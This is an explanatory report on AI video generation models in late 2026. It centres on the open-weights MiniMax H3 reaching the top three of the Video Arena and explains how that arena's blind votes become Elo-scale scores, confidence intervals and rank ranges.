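# An open-weights video model in the top three of the Video Arena ranking, November 2026

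## What was reported in November 2026

More than a dozen companies offer AI video generation models, which produce short clips from a written description, a still image or other source material. On 13 November 2026 the AI news site MarkTechPost published a ranking of these models. *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026), from the AI image and video newsletter gen-ai.news, summarised the ranking the same day. It reported that at least one open-weights model, meaning a model whose developer publishes its trained parameters for download, had reached the top three by quality. It also reported that native audio, which is sound the model produces together with the picture, had become a baseline expectation, and that standard clips had grown to between 15 and 30 seconds.

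MarkTechPost measured quality by Elo scores from the Video Arena, which is run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. People there choose between two AI videos without knowing which models made them, and the gap between two models' scores predicts the share of votes each would get against the other. MarkTechPost listed the cost of one second of video from each model next to its score. gen-ai.news considered the two numbers more useful together than either alone, because a studio may gladly pay a high price for the final version of a shot but find the same model too expensive for trying out ideas.

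### What a video model takes in and gives out

ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, one of the two leading models of spring 2026, is a fair example of the type. According to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, it accepts a text prompt plus up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips. The model can take a character's appearance, a way of moving or a visual style from these inputs. A single run produces one clip of 4 to 15 seconds, 480 or 720 pixels on the shorter edge, with dialogue, sound effects and background sound. The clip can cut between several camera shots.

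Rankings compare video models on three tasks. In text-to-video, the model gets only a written prompt and has to invent everything on screen. In image-to-video, it also gets a starting picture that sets how the people and the place look, so most of what remains is to make them move plausibly. In editing, it changes part of an existing video. *视频模型黑马杀到全球第一，30秒长镜头一次生成，价格打到Seedance 1/10* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, describes an editing test of MAGI-2, a model from the company Sand.ai, in which testers asked it to alter a little girl on the screen of a video call and leave the scene, the camera and everything else as they were.

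A model can be good at one of these and middling at another, so Artificial Analysis keeps the results separate. Its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes six benchmarks, one with sound and one without for each of the three tasks. Results differ widely between them. Pinggy's *Best Video Generation AI Models in 2026* (2026), a survey on a software company's blog, lists Google's Gemini Omni Flash as tied for seventh in text-to-video with audio in October 2026, but third in image-to-video with audio and first in image-to-video without it.

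### Downloading a model and renting one

A video model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers in its neural network that are set by training. MiniMax H3, the leading open-weights model of autumn 2026, has 33 billion of them. At two bytes per number, a common format, they take up about 66 gigabytes. Anyone with the weights and the software to run them can generate video on their own machine without connecting to the developer or paying per clip.

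According to Pinggy, the full version of LTX-2.5, a 22-billion-parameter open-weights model, requires a graphics processor with at least 80 gigabytes of memory, although slimmed-down variants run on as little as 12. HunyuanVideo 1.5, from the Chinese company Tencent, has 8.3 billion parameters and renders a clip in 75 seconds on a single RTX 4090, an Nvidia consumer graphics card.

Most people use video models without handling the weights. They use an app or write software that calls an API, a paid interface through which a program sends requests to a model on someone else's computers. The bill depends on the length of the clip in seconds. The developer keeps the weights, decides which prompts and images to accept, and can end the service, as OpenAI did when it shut down the API for its video model Sora 2 on 24 September 2026 without offering a direct replacement. A closed model is one that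 users can reach only through the developer's service or a partner's.

MiniMax publishes the weights of H3 for free download and also sells access to the model through an API, from $0.08 per second of video. This is why a ranking like MarkTechPost's lists a price for it.

Developers decide with each new version whether to publish the weights. Alibaba published the weights of its Wan models up to version 2.2 and then stopped, so Wan 2.7 and Wan 3.0 are available only as hosted services. MiniMax moved from closed to open weights after its previous model, Hailuo 2.3. According to gen-ai.news, open weights let researchers and independent developers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own material), inspect it, and run it without depending on a commercial API. The licence determines how much of this they may legally do.

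### The developers

Seven companies account for most of the models that recur in the 2026 rankings.

- MiniMax, an AI company in Shanghai, announced H3 on 31 July 2026 and released its weights on 3 August.
- ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, makes Seedance and has built it into its video-editing app CapCut, which reportedly has 736 million monthly users on phones.
- Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing group, has two separate lines of video models, Wan and HappyHorse.
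- Google makes Veo and the newer Gemini Omni Flash, which its documentation now recommends as the default for video.
- Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, makes Kling. In early November 2026 it closed an outside investment that valued the Kling business at about $18 billion, more than the stock market value of Kuaishou itself, according to DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*.
- Black Forest Labs, a German company that made its name with image generators, makes FLUX. Its FLUX 3 Max, from October 2026, is among the leaders on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, a ranking for image-to-video with sound.
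- Lightricks, an Israeli maker of photo and video apps, makes the LTX models and publishes their weights.

### The field a year earlier

gen-ai.news contrasted all this with the situation twelve months before, when video generation was "largely a closed-model game", people measured quality inconsistently, and audio was an afterthought. Only the first of these descriptions holds up well.

For an investigation published in January 2026, the newsrooms CalMatters and The Markup tested four video generators on dance scenes: OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3.1, Kling 2.5 and Hailuo 2.3. The Markup's *How we tested AI generated dance videos* (2026) says the reporters tested only closed tools, partly because these were the easiest for ordinary users to get and partly because they tended to perform better than open ones. Even so, about a third of the videos had a dancer whose appearance changed from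 frame to frame, along with odd movements and limbs. Closed models also led in user votes, holding the first nine places on the text-to-video board that Arena (2026), a different voting platform from the Video Arena, published on 27 January. Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shared the top seven.

The contrast on audio is too sharp, because Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 already came with sound in December 2025, when Gen-4.5 from the American company Runway led Artificial Analysis' text-to-video ranking with silent clips of 2 to 10 seconds. But users could not count on getting sound cheaply. *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*, another article in The Batch, gives prices from early 2026: a minute of silent video from Kling 2.5 Turbo cost $4.20, while a minute with audio cost $12 from Google and $30 from OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro. xAI's Grok Imagine 1.0 then offered video with sound for $4.20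 a minute. So since late 2025, audio has spread from some of the leading models to nearly all of them. Runway's first place came from the same Arena that MarkTechPost used a year later, but Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the scale, so the old scores can't be compared with the new ones.

Open-weights models were still far behind in late spring 2026. In a snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* from about May or June, the best of them, Lightricks' LTX-2.3 Fast, ranked 18th of 23. Its score of 976 was 235 points below the two leaders, Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse 1.0. Under the standard Elo formula, that gap means voters would prefer either leader to LTX-2.3 Fast about four times out of five. Lightricks also made the other three open-weights models on the leaderboard.

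The gap between open and closed models closed within a few weeks in summer because of one release, MiniMax's H3. MiniMax launched it on 31 July with a promise of open weights, the same day ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5 as a closed service. 虎嗅网's *实测MiniMax H3与Seedance 2.5视频模型* (2026), a hands-on comparison on a Chinese business site, tested both models with the same prompts and reference material in three rounds and found no overall winner. In a short fantasy film about a fox in a museum at night, H3 kept the space coherent and the images cinematic but skipped most of the camera instructions, while Seedance 2.5 carried out the camera moves but muddled the layout of the room. Both failed in a third round, which asked for multi-camera footage for training robots. Three prompts are a tiny sample, and the testers used the models through different products with different output resolutions,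 so the result is weak evidence about which is better. Still, it makes it hard to argue that the open model was in a lower class.

By then the American companies that had dominated in January had lost ground. OpenAI announced in March that it would discontinue Sora. The app's daily users had fallen from about a million to under 500,000, and the service cost an estimated $1 million a day to run. By October, Runway's Gen-4.5 had dropped to 23rd place among silent text-to-video models, and Wan 3.0 led text-to-video both with and without audio.

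### What the findings leave open

A place "in the top three by quality" means little without knowing which ranking it refers to, and gen-ai.news did not specify one. On Pinggy's figures from early October, H3 was second in text-to-video without audio but fourth with it. The order also differs between platforms. In the same week as MarkTechPost's ranking, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported that Seedance 2.0, Seedance 2.5 and Wan 3.0 held sixth, seventh and eighth place on Arena's video board. Rankings also change over time. On 25 November, twelve days after MarkTechPost's ranking, 智东西 reported that MAGI-2 had taken first place in image-to-video on Artificial Analysis. Sand.ai plans to publish MAGI-2's weights too but had not yet done so.

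The summary does not name the open model either. MiniMax H3 is by far the most likely candidate, but "at least one" could include others, because companies have begun to build models on H3 and enter them under their own names. Pika H3 Flex is directly below H3 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, which ranks open models for text-to-video with sound. Hyperflow H3, from the company Video Rebirth, is directly below H3 on the image-to-video ranking, *AA-Video-I2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*. Both are well ahead of every LTX model.

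The advantages of openness that gen-ai.news listed apply only to people whom the licence allows to use the weights, and H3's licence excludes the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. An American studio that wants to work with H3 therefore has to use the API, much as it would with a closed model.

People may also have voted on clips shorter than the longest a model can make. Wan 3.0 and Seedance 2.5 can generate 30 seconds in one pass and H3 can generate 15, while Gemini Omni Flash, a strong model on several boards, stops at 10. Artificial Analysis uses five-second clips for its speed measurements, according to its *Video Model Comparisons* page. If voters also saw clips of about that length, their preferences would be weak evidence of whether a model can keep a character's face the same for half a minute.

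## How the Video Arena turns votes into a ranking

The Video Arena starts with a set of prompts, collects blind votes, and uses a statistical model to turn the votes into one number per video model. Several parts of this procedure changed during 2026, including who votes, so older descriptions are often wrong.

### Prompts and clips

Each of the six benchmarks, or boards, has its own prompts and its own votes. On 3 December 2026 Artificial Analysis gave these versions and sizes:

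| Board | Version | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-video with audio | 2.1 | 1,000 |
| Text-to-video, silent | 2.1 | 500 |
| Image-to-video with audio | 2.1 | 1,000 |
| Image-to-video, silent | 2.1 | 500 |
| Editing with audio | 1.2 | 217 |
| Editing, silent | 1.1 | 102 |

Clips compete only within their own board, so a score has no meaning outside it.

Every text-to-video prompt has two main tags, a use case (such as advertising, live-action film, architecture or social media) and a capability (such as physics, human anatomy, camera control or lip sync). There are ten of each, which makes 100 combinations, so 1,000 evenly distributed prompts come to about ten per combination. For each matchup, the system picks a combination at random, with equal probability, and then a random prompt within it. The overall score therefore gives architecture as much weight as live-action film, however rarely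 people ask for architectural videos. For a single use case or capability, the category boards apply the same calculation to only the prompts with that tag.

The prompts are deliberately hard because leading models handle simple requests well. The prompt writers ask for large rather than subtle movements and for several subjects that interact. On the boards with sound, they also specify dialogue, effects and music where a scene needs them. Artificial Analysis retires a prompt once the votes on it no longer separate the models. This helps the board distinguish the best models, but it probably also makes the gaps between them larger than an ordinary user would notice, because it removes the prompts on which all the good models do equally well.

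Artificial Analysis generates a ten-second clip with each model at 1080p, 24 frames per second and a 16:9 aspect ratio, or the closest settings the model supports. Voters see ten seconds at most, shorter than the 15 to 30 seconds in MarkTechPost's ranking. If a model accepts a seed, a number that fixes the randomness in generation, Artificial Analysis sets it to 42. Most other settings follow the developer's defaults or advice, including whether software rewrites the prompt before it reaches the model.

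Artificial Analysis never upscales clips. H3 is listed on the boards as a 768p model, so evaluators see its clips at that resolution even when the competing clip is 1080p. On the boards with audio, Artificial Analysis applies a single volume adjustment to each soundtrack to bring them all toward the same loudness. This prevents a clip from winning just because it is louder, and preserves the model's balance between voices, effects and music.

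### The evaluators

The two clips in a matchup come from the same prompt and appear in random left-right order. Both play at full size in one player, and the evaluator switches between them. Evaluators can vote once each clip has played for eight seconds. On the boards with audio, Artificial Analysis asks evaluators to wear headphones and judge the sound too. They see short hints about what the prompt tests, such as lip sync or a particular camera move.

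On the text-to-video boards, about one matchup in five is a quality check, a pair of clips with a strong consensus about which is better. If an evaluator fails the checks in a session, Artificial Analysis throws out every vote from that session. Answers to the checks never count toward a score. A session of 50 matchups would contain about ten checks, and a person clicking at random would get all ten right about once in a thousand sessions. The checks should therefore detect careless voting, but they can't detect a taste that the whole panel shares, such as a liking for glossy images.

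Visitors can still vote in the Video Arena, but by 3 December 2026 public votes did not count toward any video board. The Arena is commonly described as a public vote, and Artificial Analysis long described it that way itself. Its text-to-video page from late spring 2026 attributed the rankings to "blind user votes" and invited visitors to take part. Its *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* had the same wording on 24 August. By 26 October the image-to-video page attributed the votes to "validated private evaluators", whom the firm screens before they see a matchup. Ratings with audio then used only these evaluators' votes, while ratings without audio also included public votes from before 1 January 2026.

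It is unclear whether Artificial Analysis ever counted the public votes cast between January and the autumn. The cut-off date suggests that it stopped counting public votes at the new year and left the old wording on its pages for months, but it may have counted them through the summer and removed them when it rebuilt the ratings. This makes little difference to the November ranking on the boards with audio, which by then used only the private panel. Gen-ai.news was right that "human raters" judged the videos without knowing which model made them, but these raters were not members of the public.

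A private panel is harder to manipulate. On an open site, a developer's employees or fans could learn to recognise a model's style and vote for it repeatedly. But outsiders know little about the panel. Artificial Analysis calls it "a large pool", which doesn't specify how many people are in it, where they live or which languages they speak, and language matters for a board that tests dialogue.

### The versions live on 13 November

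The text-to-video board with audio was at version 2.1 when MarkTechPost published its ranking. Artificial Analysis already referred to that version on 26 October, and it was still in place on 25 November. It used the same prompts as version 2.0, with slightly fewer models and a new statistical method.

The version MarkTechPost used is less certain for the image-to-video board with audio. On 26 October the board was at version 1.1, with a notice that 2.1 was "coming soon". By 23 November Artificial Analysis had put version 2.1 online. The switch happened between those dates, so MarkTechPost could have taken its image-to-video scores from either version. Version 2.1 introduced new prompts, organised by the same use cases and capabilities as text-to-video, and a broader choice of models.

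### From votes to scores

The calculation uses the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each competitor has a single strength and that the chance of one beating another depends only on the ratio of their strengths. If model A has strength 5 and model B has strength 2, A should win 5 votes out of 7, or 71%. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to Ernst Zermelo in 1929. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

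Strengths are awkward to read as ratios, so rankings usually convert them to the Elo scale known from chess. A model's Elo score is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of its strength, plus a constant. On this scale the chance that voters prefer A to B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

where A and B stand for the two scores. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one.

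On 25 November Artificial Analysis scored H3 at 1159 in text-to-video with audio. The reference model, Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro), is fixed at 1000. H3's 159-point lead means it should win about 71% of votes against Kling, as in the 5-to-2 example above. Pika H3 Flex, at 1124, is 35 points behind H3, so H3 should win about 55% of votes against it. H3 should win 78% against LTX-2.5 Fast, which scored 939.

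The software chooses the scores that make the full set of recorded votes most probable, and it recalculates them every hour. Two models' scores can be compared even if the models have rarely been paired, because both have been paired with many of the same opponents.

The Video Arena's "Elo scores" are Bradley-Terry results on an Elo scale. A chess federation instead adjusts both players' ratings after each game, so recent games count for more and the order of games matters. In Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*, Roland Daynauth, the first author of a University of Michigan study of ranking methods, explains that this suits AI badly because chess players improve or decline over a career, while an AI model stays the same between releases and can play many games at once. The study also found that rankings from the chess method depended heavily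 on settings chosen by its users, which Bradley-Terry doesn't have.

Votes determine only the differences between scores. Adding 200 points to every model would not change any of the predicted percentages, as Ameli and colleagues note in their account of the mathematics. Artificial Analysis therefore fixes the scale by setting Kling at 1,000. Its older boards with audio used ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 pro as the reference, which is one reason why scores from different versions look contradictory. LTX-2.3 Fast fell 140 points in text-to-video, from 976 in late spring to 836 in late November. Kling had 1,093 points on the older board, so 93 of those 140 points come from the change of reference.

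Subtracting 93 from every old score still doesn't make the two boards comparable. LTX-2.3 Fast and LTX-2.3 Pro both date from March, but Fast was 18 points ahead of Pro in late spring and 49 points behind in November. The prompts had changed in between, perhaps along with the settings and the mix of voters, and that was enough to reverse the models' order.

Scores from other platforms are even less comparable. Google's best text-to-video model had a score of 1381 on Arena as of 6 March 2026, but we can't infer from this how it would do against a model with 1159 points on the Video Arena.

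### Confidence intervals and rank ranges

Artificial Analysis publishes a 95% confidence interval with each score. In late November, H3's interval was ±13 points, or 1146 to 1172. This corresponds to an expected 70% to 73% of the votes against Kling.

H3's 8,225 votes alone would justify a narrower band. If a model wins about half its matchups, the standard error of its strength on a natural-log scale is 2 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 0.022 for H3. One unit on this scale equals about 174 Elo points, so the standard error is 3.8 points, and a 95% interval extends about twice that far on each side, or ±7.5. Lopsided results carry somewhat less information, so the interval is about ±8 for a model that wins more often than it loses.

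The older boards gave intervals of roughly this size. In late spring, Artificial Analysis listed Seedance 2.0 with 8,194 votes, almost the same number as H3, and an interval of ±9. Because Seedance was far ahead of most rivals, its own votes account for nearly all of that interval.

The difference between ±8 and ±13 comes from the new statistical method, which adds the uncertainty in every other model's rating. Much of that added uncertainty comes from Kling. Artificial Analysis sets Kling's score at exactly 1000, but its true strength is uncertain, and any error in measuring it moves all the other scores up or down. On the image-to-video board of 26 October, Kling had 5,211 votes, enough to measure its strength to within about ±9. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so with a similar number of votes for Kling in text-to-video, H3's ±8 would grow to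 about ±12. Uncertainty in the other models' ratings could easily account for the rest.

So the wider intervals are better for judging how far H3 is ahead of Kling, the reference model, but they are too wide for comparing two models when neither is the reference. An error in Kling's strength shifts H3 and Pika H3 Flex by the same amount, so it doesn't change the 35-point gap between them. Based on the two models' own votes, the uncertainty in that gap is about ±12 points, so H3's lead over Pika's version is statistically significant.

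The boards show a range next to each place, such as "1–6", for the places a model could plausibly hold. On filtered lists, such as the one for open-weights models, Artificial Analysis derives this range from the confidence intervals. On the open-weights image-to-video list of 23 November, H3 and Hyperflow H3 both had the range 1–2 because their intervals, 1118 to 1148 for H3 and 1106 to 1134 for Hyperflow H3, overlapped. In text-to-video, H3's interval lies entirely above that of Pika H3 Flex, so each model's range is a single place.

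For the full boards, the new method simulates the whole ranking. Such a simulation typically draws thousands of sets of scores compatible with the votes, ranks the models in each set, and records which places each model takes often enough to be plausible. This works better than comparing intervals by eye because it accounts for errors that the models' scores share.

The votes on the image-to-video board of 26 October clearly identified a leading group of seven models but gave very little evidence of the order within it. The seven were within 19 points of each other, so voters would prefer the first to the seventh only about 53% of the time. The leader's plausible places ranged from first to sixth, and the seventh model's from second to seventh. The eighth model was 35 points below the seventh, and its only plausible place was eighth.

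More votes would help distinguish the top models only slowly. The first and third models on that board scored 1140 and 1138. Each would need about 230,000 votes to establish that two-point difference, and neither had more than 4,300.

### What the voters judge

Evaluators compare one clip with another, so a model can win every vote and still fail at the task. When The Markup tested four generators in January 2026, none of the videos showed the dance the reporters had asked for, but a preference vote between two of these clips would still have produced a winner. The test had only nine prompts, and The Markup notes that other video benchmarks use several hundred, so it can't establish how often models fail in general. Arena votes can't establish this either, however many there are, because Elo scores measure how models perform against each other, not whether their clips follow the prompt.

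The hints are meant to deal with part of this. Without them, many people would presumably pick the prettier clip even if the camera moved left when the prompt said right. The hints bring the vote closer to an expert's judgement of whether the model did the specific thing under test, but further from what a casual viewer would choose. After reading a hint about lip sync, an evaluator may forgive a distorted hand that would put off other viewers. A trial in which half the panel voted without hints could show how much the ranking depends on them. Until there is one, it's best to read the scores as the preferences of attentive people who know what to look for.

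gen-ai.news called the blind vote a relatively rigorous signal, because it reduces the influence of developers' own claims and of models that have been tuned to a benchmark. The first half of this is convincing: a developer can't choose its best clips for the Arena. The second half holds less firmly. Developers can tune a model to please human voters too, and Artificial Analysis selects the capabilities it tests partly on the basis of its work with leading labs. Regular replacement of the prompts makes it harder to prepare for particular questions, but not for the general type.

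### What the statistics assume

The confidence intervals treat every vote as independent. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that this may make them "slightly narrow", since votes from the same evaluator or on the same prompt can be correlated. Only the firm has the data needed to calculate the effect, but H3 can illustrate its possible size. H3's 8,225 votes on 1,000 prompts come to about eight per prompt. If H3 has one clip for each prompt, as the fixed seed suggests, an unlucky clip hurts it in all eight votes. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of votes per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 8 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the variance grows by 70% and the interval by 30%. If this applied to all the models, H3's ±13 would become ±17.

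That would make the near-ties at the top of the image-to-video board even harder to resolve, but it would not put a 159-point lead over Kling at risk.

Another assumption is that one number can describe a model. A video model may beat a rival on dialogue and lose to it on animated text, but the overall score averages over both. Ameli and colleagues, working with votes on chatbots, extended the statistical model to account for correlations between competitors and used the results to sort the chatbots into tiers. The Video Arena's category boards are a simpler remedy, but their scores are less precise because each board uses only a fraction of the votes.

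Ties cause a related difficulty because Bradley-Terry doesn't account for them, and chatbot voters often find two answers equally good. The older practice was to count a tie as half a win for each side. Ameli and colleagues found that even established extensions for ties were off by more than 10% in predicting them, and they cut the error to about a hundredth with a version that lets the tendency to tie vary between pairs. The Video Arena asks evaluators to pick the clip they prefer. If they see no difference, their choice is close to random, which correctly pulls the two scores together. But two models that divide voters into opposite camps would also show up as 50%, so the votes can't distinguish them from two models that look the same to everybody.

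The Michigan study used four methods to rank models from part of the votes in two chatbot datasets, then checked the rankings against the remaining votes. Bradley-Terry was accurate only when all models had a similar number of comparisons. Otherwise, it could make a new model look stronger than it was. Glicko, a method from e-sports, handled uneven numbers best.

Vote counts on the Video Arena used to be quite uneven. In August, some models on the image-to-video board had about 2,300 votes and others had more than 15,000. By 26 October, the counts ranged from 2,322 to 5,211. A model also needs a minimum number of votes before it appears in the ranking. In late November, H3 had more votes than any other open-weights model on the text-to-video board, so the objection applies less to H3 than to a new model with few votes, such as one that takes first place within days of its launch.

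### Several entries from one developer

A developer who submits many versions of a model and publishes only the best result gets a score that is partly due to luck. Critics of Arena's chatbot ranking argued that private testing before release could raise a model's score by more than 100 points this way. Arena replied that this figure came from a simulation that used an arbitrary spread of scores and was unrelated to Arena's data. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and found that it shrank toward zero as new votes came in.

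Arena's figure is plausible if the versions differ only by luck. A model with 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 equally good models would on average score about 14 points too high. But if the versions differ in quality, a developer who tries 50 and keeps the one voters like best has found a better-liked model, and that advantage will remain as new votes come in. Whether this is cheating or ordinary product development depends on whether the developer releases that same version.

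Even 11 points would matter on the Video Arena, where the top seven image-to-video models in October spanned only 19 points. Artificial Analysis benchmarks some models before their public release, but requires that they become publicly available. New votes would also correct less error than they do for chatbots. If a model's clip for each prompt stays the same, more votes reduce the effect of chance in the voting, but the effect of chance in how the clips turned out remains until someone generates new ones.

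Developers also list multiple versions of a model openly. In August the image-to-video board contained four versions of Kling 3.0, and in October MiniMax held two of the top six places with H3 and H3 Max. In theory, extra versions don't distort anyone's Bradley-Terry score, because each score depends on the models' strengths and not on how many similar models take part. But they do push other companies down the list, so a model ranked seventh may be behind six companies or only three.

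Artificial Analysis reserves the right to decide how many versions of a model it lists. It also labels a service as "Modified" if the host has altered the model in ways that affect quality, usually to make it faster or cheaper, and may hide that service from the default view. This policy is especially useful for open-weights models, because anyone can host a cut-down copy. Together, these rules give the firm considerable discretion over what appears on the board.

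### Customers and investors

Companies that rank AI models often sell services to the companies they rank. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that Arena had reached $100 million in annualised revenue from its paid evaluation service. Artificial Analysis seems to have a similar side business. A machine-made summary of an interview with its two founders (Summify, *Artificial Analysis*) mentions private benchmarking for companies that build AI. The Artificial Analysis website lists the AI developer Anthropic alongside J.P. Morgan and the US Federal Reserve.

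It also builds benchmarks with companies in the industry. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index of AI models' skill at cyber defence with partners including Nvidia and IBM, and partners supplied some of the tests. Nvidia's Cosmos video models are on the silent image-to-video board.

The investors in Artificial Analysis have interests of their own. According to a company profile on the job site Standout, it has raised $3.5 million from backers who include the AI researcher Andrew Ng, Clem Delangue of Hugging Face, and Nat Friedman and Adam D'Angelo, whom the profile links to Meta and OpenAI respectively. MiniMax and other developers publish their open weights on Hugging Face, which would benefit if more people believed that open models had caught up. Ng founded DeepLearning.AI, whose newsletter The Batch cites the Video Arena in its coverage, and *xAI’s Cost-Effective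 Video Generator* disclosed his investment when it reported xAI's first place in the arena.

Artificial Analysis states that it takes no money from providers for a listing or a favourable result. Nothing in the published scores contradicts this, and evaluators who don't know which model they are watching can hardly favour a customer. Commercial ties, if they had any influence, would more likely affect the choice of prompts, the capabilities they test and the models on the list, because the Artificial Analysis staff who make those decisions know the models' names.

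## What a place in the top three means

The open-weights model in MarkTechPost's top three was almost certainly MiniMax H3. Few open models came near the top of the Video Arena in November 2026, and H3 ranked above all of them. On 25 November, Artificial Analysis scored Lightricks' LTX-2.5 Fast 220 points below H3 in text-to-video with audio, with only Pika H3 Flex in between. Two days earlier, its image-to-video scores were 1133 for H3, 1120 for Hyperflow H3 and 912 for LTX-2.5 Fast. If another open model was in the top three, H3 was very probably there too. Only Hyperflow H3 was close enough to have overtaken it on a given day.

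MAGI-2 did not qualify because Sand.ai had not yet published its weights. Utopai X, which Pinggy describes as a derivative of H3, was second in text-to-video with audio on 12 October. Utopai X is missing from the November list of open models, so either its developer kept the weights private or Artificial Analysis had removed it from the leaderboard.

H3 had also been near the top for three months. When MiniMax published the weights in August, Artificial Analysis ranked H3 first in editing, second in text-to-video and third in image-to-video, according to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model*. No open model had led an AI video ranking before. On the day of the release, 智东西's *又一国产模型重磅开源！有声视频编辑全球第一，16家芯片及平台首日适配* (2026) reported that H3 scored 1130 on the leaderboard for editing with audio, ahead of Gemini Omni Flash, HappyHorse 1.0 and Wan 2.7.

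### Second in August, first in October

H3's place depends on the leaderboard and the date. The early August text-to-video scores below come from two blog posts by Atlas Cloud, a company that resells access to video models and quotes Artificial Analysis. The first post (Atlas Cloud, 2026) gave the leader's score on 4 August, and the second (Atlas Cloud, 2026) gave H3's on 6 August. The October text-to-video figures come from Pinggy.

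| Date (2026) | Board | H3's place | Scores at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | Editing with audio | 1st | H3 1130 |
| 4–6 August | Text-to-video with audio | 2nd | Gemini Omni Flash 1245, H3 1238 |
| 24 August | Image-to-video with audio | 2nd (range 1–3) | Seedance 2.0 1191, H3 1184, Gemini Omni Flash 1182 |
| 24 August | Image-to-video, silent | 2nd | Gemini Omni Flash 1365, H3 1346, Seedance 2.0 1337 |
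| 12 October | Text-to-video with audio | 4th | Wan 3.0 1156, Utopai X, Seedance 2.5 1143, H3 1137 |
| 26 October | Image-to-video with audio | 1st (range 1–6) | H3 1140, FLUX 3 Max 1138, Seedance 2.5 1138 |

H3's second place in image-to-video in August was statistically firmer than its first place in October. On 24 August, the top three models were within nine points of each other, and the fourth, xAI's Grok Imagine Video 1.5, was 71 points below the third. Artificial Analysis gave H3 a rank range of 1–3, so "in the top three" was about as safe a claim as a ranking like this allows. By 26 October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Black Forest Labs all had newer models in the ranking. H3 was first among seven nearly tied models, and Artificial Analysis gave it a range of 1–6.

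A rough estimate from the published scores and intervals gives H3 about a 35% chance of having been the evaluators' true favourite in October and just under an 80% chance of having been one of their three favourites. This assumes that the models' errors are independent. Part of each interval is an error that all the models share, so the real odds may be somewhat better. They may also be worse, because a model that leads a close group has often had some luck.

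A place in the top three on that board is therefore good evidence that H3 belonged to the leading group and that no closed model was clearly better. It is weak evidence that H3 was better than the models just outside the top three. At these scores, H3 would win about 51% of votes against fourth-placed Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 and 52% against fifth-placed Wan 3.0.

On 12 October, H3 was six points short of the top three in text-to-video with audio. Seedance 2.5, in third place, would have won about 51 of every 100 votes against it. The order could easily have changed by the time MarkTechPost published its ranking on 13 November. By then the board had moved to version 2.1, which dropped a few models. If Utopai X was one of them, H3 would have moved up to third without winning any more votes. But FLUX 3 Max came out in October and may have entered above H3.

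H3's score rose from 1137 in October to 1159 in late November, but this doesn't establish that its rank improved. The change of version may account for the 22 points, and its rivals' scores may have risen too. MarkTechPost's claim best fits the image-to-video board, although H3 could also have been third in text-to-video by then.

Artificial Analysis also changed the version of H3 it tested between August and October. The August entry cost $7.80 per minute, which is MiniMax's API price for 2K video. The October entry, "MiniMax H3 (768p)", had been added within the previous month and cost $4.80 per minute, the price for 768p. MiniMax had not released the component that produces 2K output, so the August places probably depended partly on software that nobody outside the company could download. The October result was statistically less certain, but it is more relevant to the open model because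 anyone with the released weights can generate video at 768p. The hosted version may still have used a second unreleased component, which interprets prompts and reference material.

### The gap before H3

gen-ai.news saw the open model's place as a sign that the gap between open and closed systems was narrowing in video, as it had earlier in image generation. That suggests a gradual approach, but the gap in video was growing until H3 came out.

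The text-to-video board of 16 June lists each model's release month, so the earlier gap between the best closed and open models can be reconstructed from one set of scores. Among models released by the end of January 2026, the best closed one, Google's Veo 3.1, had 1094 points and the best open one, LTX-2 Fast, had 929, a difference of 165. Lightricks gained 47 points in March with LTX-2.3 Fast, the best open model on the June board, in 18th place. But Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse 1.0 reached 1211, 117 points above Veo 3.1, and the gap grew to 235. Without sound, the gap was nearly as large, with Artificial Analysis listing HappyHorse 1.0 at 1357 and the best open model, LTX-2 Pro, at 1134.

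In early August, less than two months after the June snapshot, H3 was seven points behind the leader, so open models had caught up in a single release.

Closed models had also been improving more slowly. On the image-to-video board of 26 October, Seedance 2.0 was only 17 points behind the best closed models, although it was more than half a year old. Closed models had improved more in text-to-video, where Seedance 2.0 had fallen to seventh by 12 October, roughly 40 points behind Wan 3.0. HappyHorse 1.0, joint leader in June, was 14th. Even so, an open model that matched the spring leaders was still competitive in autumn.

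The best open model was 117 points below Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro), which was on both boards, in June and 159 points above it in November, a relative rise of 276 points. Subtracting June's best open score from H3's November score gives a rise of 183, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the boards had different reference models.

Even that figure could easily be wrong by 50 points. Relative to Kling, LTX-2.3 Fast lost 47 points between the two boards and LTX-2.3 Pro gained 20, though neither was a new model. Moving a model to a new host in the Arena adds a further complication, because Artificial Analysis then discards the votes on the model's earlier clips.

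Comparing models within the November board gives a cleaner measure of progress, since the evaluators judged them all on the same prompts. H3 was 323 points ahead of LTX-2.3 Fast, the best open model in June, which means voters would choose H3 about 87% of the time.

### One model and its relatives

Most of this rise comes from H3. Lightricks released LTX-2.5 the same month H3's weights came out, and in November LTX-2.5 Fast was 54 points ahead of the better of the two LTX-2.3 models, close to the 47 points the company had gained with its previous release. At about 50 points every five months, Lightricks would need almost two years to close its 220-point gap with H3 in text-to-video.

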